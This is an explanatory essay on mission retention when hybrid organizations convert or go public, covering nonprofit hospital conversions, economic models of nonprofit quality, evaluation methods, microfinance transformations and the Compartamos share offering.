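# What happens to social missions when hybrid organizations go public or convert

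## What is a hybrid organization, and what changes when it converts or lists?

A hybrid organization pursues a social purpose and earns commercial income, whatever its legal form. Hot Bread Kitchen, a bakery described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, is a small example. Its sales pay for a social mission and reduce its need for donations, grants and subsidies. Microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor borrowers and earn their income from the interest, are also hybrids, as are most American hospitals, which charge patients and insurers but also treat people who cannot pay. In *The governance of social enterprises*, Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014) note that managers of hybrids face the difficulty of being accountable for both social and financial performance, and to more than one group of stakeholders.

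Some hybrids that began as charities become investor-owned companies, and some companies with a social purpose sell shares to the public. Cutler and Horwitz (2000), in *Converting Hospitals from Not-for-Profit to For-Profit Status*, counted 330 American hospitals that gave up nonprofit form between 1970 and 1995, about 7 percent of the total, with 44 of them in 1995. Microfinance charities and Blue Cross health insurers have made the same change. Among AI developers, OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. The question in every case is mission retention, or how far the organization still delivers its stated social purpose afterwards, judged by outcomes rather than its charter. Mission drift is a move away from that purpose, such as lending to richer clients or closing an unprofitable ward.

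### Nonprofits, shares and control

A nonprofit can make a profit, but the law forbids it to pay that profit to the people who control it, such as its directors or officers. Lawyers call this rule the non-distribution constraint. If a nonprofit hospital ends the year with $5 million left over, its board can build a clinic, save the money or raise nurses' pay, but the directors cannot share it among themselves. A nonprofit therefore has no shareholders. Hwang and Lund (2025) stress in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that, as a result, nobody with their own money at stake can elect or remove the directors.

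An organization converts when it changes from nonprofit to investor-owned form, by sale, restructuring or transfer of assets. Writers on microfinance call this "transformation". For example, a nonprofit hospital converts when it sells its buildings and business to a hospital company. A company lists when a stock exchange admits its shares, usually through an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. A nonprofit has no shares, so it must convert before it can list, but it can convert without ever listing. Anthropic listed without converting because its founders had set it up as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

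Shares usually carry both cash-flow rights, which are claims on the profits, and control rights, which are the power to choose directors and make decisions. Different parties can hold these rights. At Hershey, the listed American candy maker, a trust that supports a school for low-income children owns a minority of the shares but a majority of the votes, so it chooses the board while outside investors have the larger claim on profits. Hwang and Lund give another example, the drug company Novo Nordisk, which a Danish foundation controls. Whoever holds control can also sell it. In 2002 the Hershey trust negotiated a $12.5 billion sale to Wrigley and dropped the plan only after the community protested and the state intervened.

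### How the change happens

In some American states a nonprofit hospital can convert on its own by filing new articles of incorporation, but most conversions involve a buyer. In 1985 Wesley Medical Center in Wichita, Kansas, sold its assets to the Hospital Corporation of America (HCA), a large for-profit chain, for about $265 million. About $40 million went to clear debt. Federal tax law does not allow the proceeds of such a sale to enrich private individuals, so most of the rest, about $200 million, went to a charity, the Kansas Health Foundation. Charities funded this way are known as conversion foundations. After such a sale, the seller has money but no further say in the hospital beyond what the buyer promised. Cutler and Horwitz report that selling boards often relied on promises to keep services such as emergency rooms open, and that many of these promises were vague or unwritten.

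A nonprofit can instead move its business into a company that it partly owns. HealthOne, a nonprofit hospital system in Denver, did this in the mid-1990s, when it had about $350 million of debt and $550 million of assets. It formed a 50-50 joint venture with Columbia/HCA, the successor to the company that had bought Wesley. HealthOne had as many board seats as Columbia and could veto its decisions, but Columbia ran the hospitals day to day under an exclusive contract. Columbia also lent the money that cleared HealthOne's debt and leased another hospital to the venture. In 1996, according to press and other public reports, the venture paid Columbia about $60 million in interest and $19 million in rent, and had $19 million of profit left to divide. By those figures, HealthOne's half of the profit was about $9.5 million, out of $98 million in interest, rent and profit. The figures don't show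 that HealthOne made a bad deal, because the interest and rent paid for money and buildings that Columbia had put in. But an ownership percentage alone is weak evidence of who runs a business or how much each side takes out of it.

A public share offering can leave an organization's stated purpose unchanged. It brings in investors who have a claim on the profits and, unless the company issues shares with unequal votes, a say in choosing directors. When an organization converts and then lists some years later, researchers have to separate the effects of the two events, and the conversion may have been preparation for the listing.

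### Why ownership could matter

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave what is still the leading explanation of why nonprofits exist in a 1980 article, *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*. Profit-seeking firms serve buyers well when buyers can compare offers, agree on terms and tell afterwards whether the seller kept the bargain. These conditions don't hold in nursing homes, where residents may be too frail to judge their care, complain or move elsewhere, and an insurer often pays the bill. Hansmann called this problem contract failure. He argued that the non-distribution constraint works as a second, broader contract because it commits all the organization's earnings to the service, so buyers can expect its managers to cut fewer corners. He accepted that nonprofits might run less efficiently, but argued that this assurance would sometimes be worth the lost efficiency.

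Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, put a version of this argument into a simple model. An entrepreneur chooses a legal form, then sells one unit of a service at a price P, and only afterwards chooses its quality, q. No court can verify quality, so no contract can fix it. Higher quality costs more cash, c(q), and each further improvement costs more than the last. Low quality has a cost too, though not in cash: the entrepreneur loses b, in reputation or peace of mind, for every unit by which q falls short of an ideal level q*. The owner of a for-profit firm keeps the cash and maximizes

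P − c(q) − b(q* − q).

The best choice is the quality at which one more unit would cost exactly b, or c′(q) = b. The head of a nonprofit cannot take the cash. The surplus is useful only as perquisites, such as better offices or longer holidays, and a dollar spent that way is worth only d to the person who enjoys it, where d is less than one. The head of the nonprofit therefore maximizes

d[P − c(q)] − b(q* − q),

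and stops where c′(q) = b/d. Since b/d is larger than b, the nonprofit supplies higher quality. With invented values of c(q) = q²/2, b = 2 and d = 0.5, the for-profit firm chooses a quality of 2 and the nonprofit a quality of 4. The nonprofit's head need not be a kinder person. A dollar saved by hiring a worse teacher is worth fifty cents to someone who cannot take it home, and the damage to reputation is as large as before.

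Conversion raises d to one, and quality falls from 4 to 2 with the same people in charge. Buyers who expected this would not pay the higher price, so the commitment has value only if the entrepreneur cannot collect the revenue, then convert and keep the profits. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law made the commitment fairly credible because it restricts the use of the money when a hospital converts, though they acknowledged some abuses. The model also suggests that quality depends on the d of whoever makes the decisions. If investors buy cash-flow rights while control stays with trustees who cannot take the profits, the weaker incentive might survive, at least until the managers under them receive shares.

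Glaeser and Shleifer's model is less helpful in predicting which nonprofits convert. As net revenue rises, taking it as perquisites instead of cash becomes a greater sacrifice and the for-profit form looks better, so very profitable nonprofits should be rare. Yet most hospitals that convert are financially weak. Glaeser and Shleifer explain these conversions by pointing to the doctors, who value nonprofit status because it assures them that surpluses will go to their pay and research. When there is no surplus, they have less reason to value it. Because the theory can explain conversion by both rich and poor nonprofits, it is hard to test by looking at which ones convert.

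Contract failure does not explain every nonprofit owner. Hwang and Lund point to the foundations that own Mahle, a German maker of car parts, and IKEA, which sells furniture that buyers can easily judge for themselves. They propose that a purpose can partly replace shareholders by giving managers direction and motivating staff, and that people believe in the purpose because the organization gives up profit for it. If so, a conversion could weaken a mission even where customers are well informed.

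*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, rejects the idea that nonprofits are generally more trustworthy. Poor quality saves effort as well as money, and a nonprofit's manager can enjoy the extra leisure even without being able to keep the money. Adding a cost of effort to Glaeser and Shleifer's model narrows the gap between nonprofits and for-profits but does not close it, as long as poor quality also saves some money. The objection is much stronger where nobody would notice or mind poor quality, because b is then zero and both forms supply the minimum.

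### The case for conversion

A nonprofit cannot sell shares, so it has to grow on donations, surpluses and borrowing. Cutler and Horwitz write that people most often cite the need for capital as the reason for converting a hospital. Two Denver hospitals that later belonged to HealthOne first converted in 1985, when their nonprofit parent sold them to AMI, a for-profit chain. AMI invested nearly $100 million in them within five years and promised to maintain their existing level of care for the poor. New capital can matter for the mission, since an organization that doubles in size may serve more poor people even if they become a smaller share of its customers. But investors' money can also run out. By 1991, after a leveraged buyout (a takeover funded largely with borrowed money), AMI was so deep in debt that it stopped work on a half-built patient tower, and a new nonprofit bought the hospitals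 back.

The other argument is that large chains may be more efficient, with better managers and data systems and the ability to enter and leave markets faster. Cutler and Horwitz caution that being good at raising shareholder value is different from being good at serving the original purpose, and that a nonprofit that needs better management could hire it for a fee. Still, being a nonprofit doesn't guarantee good management. *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2026) describes nonprofit governance as relatively weak, because decision-makers' interests are less closely tied to the organization's goals. State attorneys general are supposed to oversee charities, but Hwang and Lund note that they generally lack the resources to do it carefully. HealthOne raised its executives' salaries by 20 to 33 percent while its debts were pushing it towards a deal with Columbia.

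An organization can drift from its mission even if it has no investors, and something other than ownership may keep it on mission. Battilana, a scholar of organizations at Harvard Business School, observed that hybrids able to pursue both social and financial goals over time seem to share a culture that keeps the two in balance.

Several of Wesley's former directors said they were choosing between having a hospital and having a hospital plus cash. This is the most attractive case for conversion, and it depends on the buyer running the hospital much as before.

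### How researchers measure the effect

For microfinance, the usual measure of social mission is depth of outreach, or how poor the clients are. Researchers often approximate it by average loan size, assuming that poorer people borrow less, although the average also rises when long-standing clients prosper. Portfolio yield, which is interest and fee income divided by the average loan portfolio, shows what borrowers pay. For hospitals, a common measure is uncompensated care, which is made up of charity care and bad debt. *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) looks at spending on emergency rooms, the treatment of patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and the provision of social workers. It divides hospital-level outcomes by the number of beds, so that a hospital that only shrank would not appear to have abandoned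 its mission.

None of these measures captures the kind of quality Glaeser and Shleifer had in mind. As they point out, quality that the parties cannot write into a contract or prove in court is also likely to be hard for a researcher to measure. A study that finds no change in measured quality is therefore only weak evidence that quality stayed the same.

Comparing an organization before and after its conversion is also misleading because organizations that convert differ from the rest to begin with, a problem statisticians call selection bias. Herpfer and colleagues followed 5,064 hospitals that started as nonprofits, of which 509 converted between 1991 and 2019. The converters were smaller and in worse financial condition, and conversion was often a last resort before closure. If care got worse after conversion, an existing decline may simply have continued. If it got better, the cause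 may have been new money or the departure of bad managers, either of which could have come without a change of form. Organizations may also convert because their missions have already drifted and their leaders think commercially. The boards in both of Cutler and Horwitz's case studies consisted mainly of businessmen. Christoph Herpfer told the Darden School of Business that researchers could find data to confirm whatever belief they started with.

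Difference-in-differences is the standard first remedy. It subtracts the change in similar organizations that did not convert from the change in those that did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers record uncompensated care as a share of hospital spending:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that converted | 6.0% | 4.5% | −1.5 points |
| Similar hospitals that stayed nonprofit | 6.5% | 5.5% | −1.0 point |
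| Difference-in-differences | | | −0.5 point |

Uncompensated care fell by 1.5 points at hospitals that converted, but it also fell by a full point at hospitals that did not, perhaps because more people in the region gained insurance. The estimated effect of conversion is therefore half a point, rather than the 1.5 points a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

The calculation assumes that, without the conversion, the average outcome in both groups would have changed by the same amount. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) formally sets out this assumption, known as parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the conversion. If the converters were in such trouble that their uncompensated care would have fallen by 1.5 points anyway, the true effect in the example is zero.

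Hospitals in the comparison group can also react to the conversion. Herpfer and colleagues found that emergency visits rose at nonprofit hospitals near a converting one, which makes the converter's cuts look larger. Cutler and Horwitz saw nonprofit hospitals copy the billing practices of for-profit rivals a few years later, and such imitation makes the conversion's effect look smaller.

An event study extends the method over many years. Researchers count time from each organization's own conversion, so year zero is 1996 for a hospital that converted in 1996 and 2003 for one that converted in 2003. They estimate the effect separately for each year before and after conversion, usually relative to the year just before it. A gap that opens well before year zero suggests that the converters were already on a different path. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) explains that the design doesn't need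 a separate control group when organizations convert at different times, but researchers must then assume that earlier trends would have continued. Flat trends before conversion are reassuring, but they don't prove that the assumption holds. *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025) distinguishes the assumption that trends are parallel after the event from the stronger assumption that they are parallel in every period. Researchers can directly check only the periods before the event.

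An instrumental variable is a source of variation that makes conversion more or less likely but affects the outcome in no other way. Herpfer and colleagues used state laws, scoring each state from 0 to 3, with one point each for requiring the attorney general's approval of a conversion, requiring a second agency's approval, and requiring a "certificate of need" for major health investments and changes of ownership. Hospitals in states with higher scores converted less often. Comparing outcomes across hospitals by state score let the researchers separate the effect of converting from the hospitals' own reasons for doing it. The laws did not affect conversions in the opposite direction or hospital mergers in general, which supports the method. The certificate of need is its weakest part, because states introduced that rule to limit spending on health facilities, and it could change what a hospital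 offers even if the hospital has no plans to convert. The estimate also applies most directly to hospitals whose decision to convert depended on the law, and these may differ from hospitals that would have converted under any rules.

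## What happened to poor borrowers when microfinance charities became companies?

In 1992 the Bolivian microfinance charity PRODEM became BancoSol, a regulated bank with shareholders. More than 200 lenders have since done the same, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, and a few of the largest, such as Compartamos in Mexico and SKS in India, later sold shares to the public. After converting, lenders on average charged lower interest rates and made much larger loans. Researchers disagree about whether the larger loans mean that poor borrowers lost out.

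### Why the charities converted

Microfinance charities often convert so that they can take deposits, as D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues explain in *From NGOs to banks* (2016). Most countries let only regulated institutions collect savings from the public, and most bank regulators will license only companies with shareholders or cooperatives with members, because a charity has no owners to answer for it if it gets into trouble. Deposits can be cheaper than other funding. Rashid Bajwa, the head of Pakistan's largest microfinance programme, faced rates of up to 18 percent on loans from commercial banks and called conversion "a need, not a choice". Savings accounts also help poor clients, who often have no safe place to keep money.

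Conversion also gives a charity access to commercial debt and equity, and international investors like the reporting duties that come with a banking licence. *Microfinance Meets the Market* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2009) reports that supporters of commercial microfinance hoped investors would provide $30 billion a year, up from about $4 billion at the time. In their view, a charity that turns investors away leaves millions of people with moneylenders or no credit.

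Cull and colleagues doubted this, citing data from 2002 to 2004 on 346 lenders with nearly 18 million borrowers. Nonprofits generally served poorer households than for-profit lenders, and many nonprofits covered their costs in full. Most lenders serving poorer customers earned too little to interest investors who cared only about profit. The foreign money in microfinance had so far come from donor agencies and "social investors", who accept lower returns.

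Investors might prefer richer clients because small loans cost more to make relative to their size. A loan officer can spend as long on a loan of $150 as on one of $1,500. If the work cost a hypothetical $30, that would be 20 percent of the small loan and 2 percent of the large one. Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch found this tension between profit and serving the poor in *Financial Performance and Outreach* (2007), which compared 124 lenders in 49 countries. Village banks, which lend through large groups of neighbours, made loans of about $150 on average. Women made up 88 percent of their clients, and the banks' annual losses equalled 8 percent of their assets. Lenders that dealt with individuals made loans of $1,220 on average and earned a small profit, and 46 percent of their clients were women. Some lenders made a profit while serving poor clients. The data had only one observation per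 lender, so they could not show what happens when a charity converts.

### Lower interest rates and larger loans

D'Espallier and colleagues followed 66 lenders through their conversions, using data from 1993 to 2011. From each lender's years as a charity, they estimated how its results varied with its size, age, number of borrowers, national income and the calendar year. They then predicted what its later results would have been if it had stayed a charity. The estimated effect of conversion is the actual result minus the prediction, averaged from the year of conversion to seven years afterwards. The study had no control group of lenders that never converted.

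| | Mean before | Mean after | Effect the model attributes to conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio yield | 39.5% | 33.6% | −3.9 points |
| Operating costs, as a share of loans | 31.1% | 21.8% | −1.1 points |
| Cost of funds | 9.4% | 8.6% | −4.4 points |
| Return on assets | 2.6% | 2.9% | −3.4 points |
| Return on equity | 14.8% | 13.0% | +5.6 points |
| Average loan | $566 | $1,368 | no estimate |

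The most favourable finding for conversion is the fall in portfolio yield, which measures what borrowers pay. The version published in *World Development* in 2017 repeats this finding. Yield dropped from 37.7 percent in the year of conversion to 30.0 percent seven years later, compared with the model's prediction of 36 to 40 percent. The researchers offer plausible explanations. Regulators limit the fees and compulsory savings that make loans more expensive, and some cap interest rates. Growing lenders also face more competition, and larger loans cost less to make per dollar.

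Much of the change came before the legal conversion, by which time yield had been falling for three years. The Kenyan lender K-Rep decided to convert in 1994 and received its banking licence in 1999. Roy Mersland, who co-wrote the study, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that lenders normally began changing their business three to five years before conversion and continued for at least five years afterwards. In the model, other trends account for about 2 points of the 5.9-point fall in yield and more than 8 points of the 9.3-point fall in operating costs. Some of those trends may have been preparation for conversion, in which case the model understates its effect. But if competition was already pushing yields down, they would have kept falling without conversion, and the model overstates its effect.

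D'Espallier and colleagues reran the analysis with six other models. In five of them, the estimated fall in yield was between 3.8 and 7.1 points. For the sixth, they used lenders that had not yet converted to make a separate prediction for each year from 2002 to 2006, and the estimated fall was only 0.1 point. This model is the study's closest equivalent to a control-group comparison, although it cannot adjust for permanent differences between lenders. The researchers regard the fall in interest rates as confirmed. Because one result is so close to zero, a safer conclusion is that yields fell around the time of conversion and that conversion probably contributed.

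The profit estimates are less reliable. Actual return on equity was 16 percent in the year of conversion and 15 percent seven years later. The estimated gain is large because the model predicted that the return would have fallen to −17 percent without conversion. For the same year, it predicted a return on assets of almost 9 percent. A lender with positive equity cannot have a positive return on assets and a negative return on equity, so the two predictions are hard to reconcile, even as averages across lenders. In five of the six other models, the average effect on return on equity was negative, and the researchers advise caution with the return on equity result. The improvement among weaker lenders is clearer. Half of the lenders covered their operating costs from their own revenue seven years before conversion, and at least three-quarters did afterwards.

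After the charities became companies, their debt rose from 3.5 to 4.9 times equity, and at least half of them stopped relying on donations. The average number of depositors rose from about 8,000 to 53,000, but the median was only 98, so a few large savings banks account for most of the increase. Loan portfolios kept growing as lenders added customers and made larger loans, but growth slowed from 91 percent a year to 48 percent.

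The average loan rose from $566 in the years before conversion to $1,368 in the years after. These figures are not adjusted for inflation or economic growth, and the researchers did not run loan size through their prediction model. As a share of national income per head, the average loan rose from 17 to 29 percent, an increase of about 70 percent, compared with about 140 percent in dollars. The timing suggests that conversion mattered, since loans had been growing modestly, then jumped in the year of conversion and again in the year after.

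### Did lenders move away from the poor?

Converted lenders also had larger average loans than unconverted ones in two studies that D'Espallier and colleagues summarize. Frank compared 25 lenders of each kind, and Chahine and Tannir compared 68 matched pairs. Converted lenders increased their client numbers in both studies, but Frank found that the proportion of women fell.

*Institutional transformation and mission drift in microfinance* (Wagenaar, 2012) is the largest study of conversion. It covers 1,558 lenders in 102 countries from 1996 to 2010, including 59 charities that changed their legal type. Of these, 43 became for-profit and 16 became another kind of nonprofit financial institution. Wagenaar used a fixed-effects model, which compares each lender with itself over time. This controls for permanent differences between lenders, such as country or founding purpose, but not for other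 changes that happened alongside the conversion.

Average loans relative to national income rose significantly at the charities that became for-profit, but not at those that stayed nonprofit. Wagenaar's before-and-after estimate for the for-profit group is 0.22. The tables make sense only if the loan variable is in logarithms, which would mean loans grew by about 24 percent. That is much less than the raw doubling in dollars because the model also accounts for growth in the lender's assets, its age and the general economy. Wagenaar concludes that conversion to for-profit form may cause mission drift.

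The evidence on women is weaker. Their share of borrowers fell by about 3 percentage points after lenders changed type, with a standard error of 1.6 points, and Wagenaar could not link the fall to for-profit status in particular. The fall was smaller in countries with more gender inequality, perhaps because lenders there tried harder to keep serving women. Wagenaar and D'Espallier's team both used the MIX, a database of figures that lenders submit themselves, so they probably studied many of the same conversions, and their agreement that loans grew is not independent confirmation.

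Mersland and Strøm (2010) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Microfinance mission drift?*, using rating agencies' data on 379 lenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008. The average loan, adjusted for purchasing power, was 2.2 percent smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although average income in developing countries almost doubled over roughly the same period. Rural and group lending became slightly more common, but the share of lenders with a policy of favouring women fell by about a third from 2001.

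This does not contradict Wagenaar, because the average for an industry can stay flat while converted lenders move towards richer clients, if enough new lenders serve poor ones. Mersland and Strøm did not isolate conversions, and called for studies that would. *Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009) analysed 2007 data on 600 lenders in 84 countries and found signs of drift among those that were commercializing rapidly. This supports the idea that drift can be concentrated in part of the industry.

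Mersland and Strøm also offered a theory of what drives loan size, and it helps to explain why conversion could push in either direction. Leaving out deposits and risk, suppose that a lender earns a margin *m* on each dollar lent, after paying for its funds, and that each client costs *c* a year to serve. Profit per client on a loan of size *L* is then *p* = *mL* − *c*, which means that

*L* = (*p* + *c*) / *m*.

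If a lender earns a margin of 30 cents on each dollar it lends, spends $60 per client and wants a profit of $15 per client, its average loan has to be $250. If new shareholders want a profit of $30 instead, the average loan has to be $300. If better management cuts costs to $45 and the profit target stays at $15, an average loan of $200 is enough.

An increase of one standard deviation in profit per client was associated with an increase of about 0.54 standard deviations in the average loan, compared with 0.85 for cost per client. Mersland and Strøm concluded that reducing costs would do more to keep lenders serving poor clients than worrying about commercialization. The result for profit was only weakly significant and disappeared when they looked at year-to-year changes, while the result for cost held in every version of the analysis.

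### Clients added or clients abandoned?

Nearly all of this evidence relies on the average loan size as a measure of clients' poverty. Suppose that a charity has 1,000 clients who each borrow $300. It converts, keeps all of them and adds 300 shopkeepers who borrow $2,000 each. The average loan rises from $300 to $692, even though no poor client has left. The average would be almost the same if the lender had instead replaced 231 of its poor clients with shopkeepers.

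| | Clients borrowing $300 | Clients borrowing $2,000 | Average loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before conversion | 1,000 | 0 | $300 |
| After adding richer clients | 1,000 | 300 | $692 |
| After replacing poor clients | 769 | 231 | $693 |

The median loan doesn't show whether lenders added shopkeepers or replaced their original clients with them, since it is $300 in both cases. The share of women doesn't show this reliably either. If 80 percent of the original clients and half of the added shopkeepers were women, the share would fall to 73 percent even though no woman had lost her loan.

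Portfolio yield has the same problem. If the original clients pay 40 percent interest and the shopkeepers pay 25 percent, the lender now collects $270,000 in interest on $900,000 of loans, a yield of 30 percent. Yield has fallen by 10 points even though nobody pays less than before. Operating costs also fall as a share of lending because the loans are larger. The lower interest rates and better efficiency that D'Espallier's team found could therefore partly result from the shift to larger loans. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether new or existing clients gained most from lower rates.

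Mersland told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the larger loans could mean the lender had moved to wealthier customers, or that better funding let it lend the same customers the amounts they needed. He also said that some poor clients do lose access, because banks require more documents than charities do, and people without tax cards, marriage certificates or basic accounts often cannot borrow from them. Average loan size cannot show how many people this affected.

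Whether adding richer clients counts as mission drift depends on what the lender promised. Armendáriz and Szafarz, in a chapter on the meaning of the term, begin with the mission that lenders advertise. A charity that promised to reduce poverty has kept to its mission if it serves as many poor people as before, and serves them as well. If it promised to concentrate on the poorest, adding a large business lending to shopkeepers departs from that mission, even if no existing borrowers have left.

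Client records could settle much of the dispute. The most useful figure would be the number of poor clients before and after conversion, with poverty measured by a short household survey instead of by loan size. Researchers would also need to know how many pre-conversion clients remained several years later, and whether poorer ones left faster than at similar charities that didn't convert. Wagenaar, as well as Mersland and Strøm, suggested measuring the size of first loans to new borrowers. This would show whom the lender was now recruiting, without the distortion from old clients who borrowed more as their businesses grew. Interest rates for each loan size would show whether poor clients also paid lower rates when yield fell.

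These data would measure access to credit, not whether borrowers benefited from it. D'Espallier and colleagues cite six experimental studies that found microfinance had little effect on poverty in the short to medium term. Their own data end in 2011 and Wagenaar's end in 2010, so neither study covers later conversions.

### Shareholders or supervisors?

A charity that converts usually gains shareholders and a bank supervisor at about the same time, and either could push it towards larger loans. Complying with banking rules is expensive for a small lender. Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2011), in *Does Regulatory Supervision Curtail Microfinance Profitability and Outreach?*, mention one rough estimate that compliance costs 5 percent of assets in the first year and at least 1 percent a year after that. Across the 245 lenders they studied, women made up 64 percent of borrowers at those that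 received inspection visits from a financial supervisor, compared with 73 percent at the rest. The inspected lenders' loans were also more than twice as large relative to the incomes of the country's poorest people.

Supervisors tend to inspect lenders that are already more commercial, so the researchers used instrumental variables, which combined how often a country inspected its large banks with either the lender's legal form or whether it took deposits. With these adjustments, regular inspection reduced the share of women by 32 to 37 percentage points and had no significant effect on profitability. The adjusted effect on the share of women is more than three times the raw gap, so it calls for caution. Legal form and deposit-taking may well influence whom a lender serves in ways unrelated to inspection, which would make them poor instruments. For loan size, the instrument based on deposits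 failed the researchers' own check.

Cull and colleagues made a simpler and more convincing comparison by dividing lenders according to their main source of money. Among those funded mainly by deposits and commercial loans, regularly inspected lenders had a share of women borrowers 19 points lower than the rest, after controlling for size, age and lending method. Among those funded mainly by donations, cheap loans and equity, inspected lenders did not differ significantly in their share of women or loan size, but their return on assets was 16 points lower. Commercially funded lenders seem to have responded to the cost of supervision by serving fewer women, while the others accepted lower returns. Conversion typically brings both commercial funding and supervision, the combination associated with a lower share of women. However, the study has no figures from before supervision began, so supervisors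 may simply have inspected lenders that already served fewer women.

The conversion studies cannot separate the effect of for-profit ownership from that of regulation either. Only five of the 66 lenders in D'Espallier's sample were unregulated, and Wagenaar did not know when each lender came under supervision. The 16 charities that changed type but remained nonprofit did not make significantly larger loans, even though regulators oversee most institutions of the type they became. This suggests that for-profit ownership caused the larger loans, but 16 lenders are too few to settle the question.

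Bangladesh's regulator, unlike most, does not require licensed lenders to have shareholders or members. D'Espallier and colleagues describe research by Khalily and colleagues on 182 licensed lenders there, whose effective interest rate fell from around 36 to 27 percent because the regulator imposed a ceiling. Regulation alone can evidently make loans cheaper for borrowers, so some of the fall in yield after conversions elsewhere may be due to regulation rather than the new owners.

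## What happened when microfinance lenders sold shares to the public?

Compartamos in Mexico listed in 2007, SKS in India in 2010 and ACLEDA in Cambodia in 2020. All three began as charities and became companies years before listing, so some of the changes that critics blame on the stock market had already happened. With only three cases and no control group, this evidence can make some explanations less likely but cannot measure the effect of listing.

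### The Compartamos offering

Compartamos grew out of Gente Nueva, a Mexican youth organization that ran health and food programmes in poor communities. In 1990 it began lending in Oaxaca and Chiapas to groups of women whose members guaranteed one another's loans. Richard Rosenberg traced its finances in a note for CGAP (2007), a microfinance policy group at the World Bank that had given the charity $2 million. In all, donors put $6.3 million of grants and very cheap loans into building up the lending business.

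In 2000 the charity moved its lending into a for-profit finance company, whose first shareholders paid in about $6 million. The charity took the largest stake. Accion, an American nonprofit that supports microfinance lenders, and the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm, also bought shares. Managers and other Mexican investors bought the rest with their own money. The company grew from about 64,000 borrowers in 2000 to 616,000 at the end of 2006, by which time it had a banking licence. It put more than 80 percent of its profits back into lending and earned an average return on equity of 53 percent a year, so the shareholders' $6 million had grown to a book value of $126 million by the end of 2006.

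In April 2007 Compartamos's shareholders sold about 30 percent of the bank at 40 pesos ($3.65) a share. Investors had ordered 13 times as many shares as were on offer. The bank issued no new shares, so it received none of the money. Rosenberg put the proceeds at about $450 million. Accion's *Oferta Pública Inicial de Banco Compartamos* (InSight, 2007) gives $468 million.

| Shareholder | Stake before | Stake after | Approximate proceeds |
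|---|---|---|---|
| Compartamos charity | 39.2% | 31.8% | over $100 million |
| Accion | 18.1% | 9.0% | $135 million |
| IFC | 10.6% | 7.9% | $40 million |
| Managers and other private investors | 32.2% | 21.2% | over $150 million |
| New investors | none | 29.9% | |

The original investors had earned about 100 percent a year for eight years, but well over half of the money from the sale went to organizations that could not distribute it to private owners. The Compartamos charity planned to spend its share on health and nutrition for poor Mexicans, and Accion planned to support lenders in other countries. Rosenberg concluded that the early grants had not gone to private investors, because the charities had bought their shares with grant money and kept the gains.

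### Where the profit came from

Buyers of Compartamos's shares paid more than 12 times book value. When Bank Rakyat Indonesia, a much older bank with a large microfinance business, listed in 2003, its shares sold for 1.4 times book value. Compartamos's price partly reflected a shortage of Mexican shares and the prospect of cheap deposits, but Rosenberg attributed much of it to what borrowers paid on their loans.

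In 2005 Compartamos's portfolio yield was 86 percent, and value-added tax raised the cost to borrowers above 100 percent. The median yield for lenders worldwide was 31 percent. Compartamos's unusually small loans explain part of the difference. For every $100 of loans, Compartamos spent about $36 on operations, $14 on funding, $11 on tax and $3 on bad debts, and kept nearly $24 as profit. If it had accepted a 15 percent return on equity, which was normal for Mexican banks, its yield could have been 68 percent. On a typical balance of $440, that would have saved a borrower about $80 a year before tax.

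Compartamos set its high rates during a currency crisis in 1995, to keep up with inflation. After inflation fell, its leaders kept them high to pay for faster growth. Rosenberg thought this defensible while Compartamos was a charity, because existing clients were overpaying so that it could reach more poor women, and nobody could take the surplus out. After 2000 the surplus also enriched private shareholders. Rosenberg doubted that the bank still needed it to grow. Social investors were competing to fund lenders like Compartamos, and the bank had room to borrow more because its debt was only 1.35 times its equity.

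The behaviour of the owners with a social purpose troubled Rosenberg most. Accion, the IFC and the charity together held two-thirds of the shares before the listing, enough to insist on lower interest rates. He found it hard to distinguish the company's decisions from those of a purely profit-maximizing business.

Two conflicts of interest may help explain this. Directors and managers held almost 24 percent of the shares, so the people setting prices gained personally from high profits. The nonprofit owners could spend their gains on other good causes. *To whom should we be fair*, Ashta and Hudon's analysis of the case, argues that being fair to one group often means being less fair to another. Here, poor borrowers in Mexico were helping to fund Accion's work elsewhere. A charity's control protects customers only if the charity puts them ahead of its other uses for the money.

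The listing did weaken that control, reducing the three social-purpose owners' stake from 68 percent of the shares to just under 49 percent. Rosenberg calculated that the new investors had paid 27 times the bank's 2006 profit, and he expected them to have little patience with any pricing policy that held profits down. But he dated the basic conflict to the arrival of private shareholders in 2000, seven years before the listing.

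### Yunus's criticism and the bank's reply

Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh and shared the 2006 Nobel Peace Prize with it, became the best-known critic of the sale. In a BusinessWeek interview reposted in NextBillion's *Online Extra* (2007), he said that microcredit was created "to fight the money lender, not to become the money lender". Grameen charged 20 percent interest. In *Sacrificing Microcredit for Megaprofits*, Yunus (2011) argued that to make loans profitable for shareholders, lenders had to raise interest rates and sell and collect the loans more aggressively.

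Compartamos's rates, however, fell. Carlos Danel, its co-chief executive, told BusinessWeek that they had dropped by 30 percent in six years as the bank became more efficient. The Economist reported in June 2008 that the bank charged at least 79 percent, compared with 115 percent seven years earlier. Accion's figures show that the yield was already down to 82 percent in 2006, so nearly all of the fall came before the listing. The evidence supports Yunus's point about the level of the rates better than his point about their direction.

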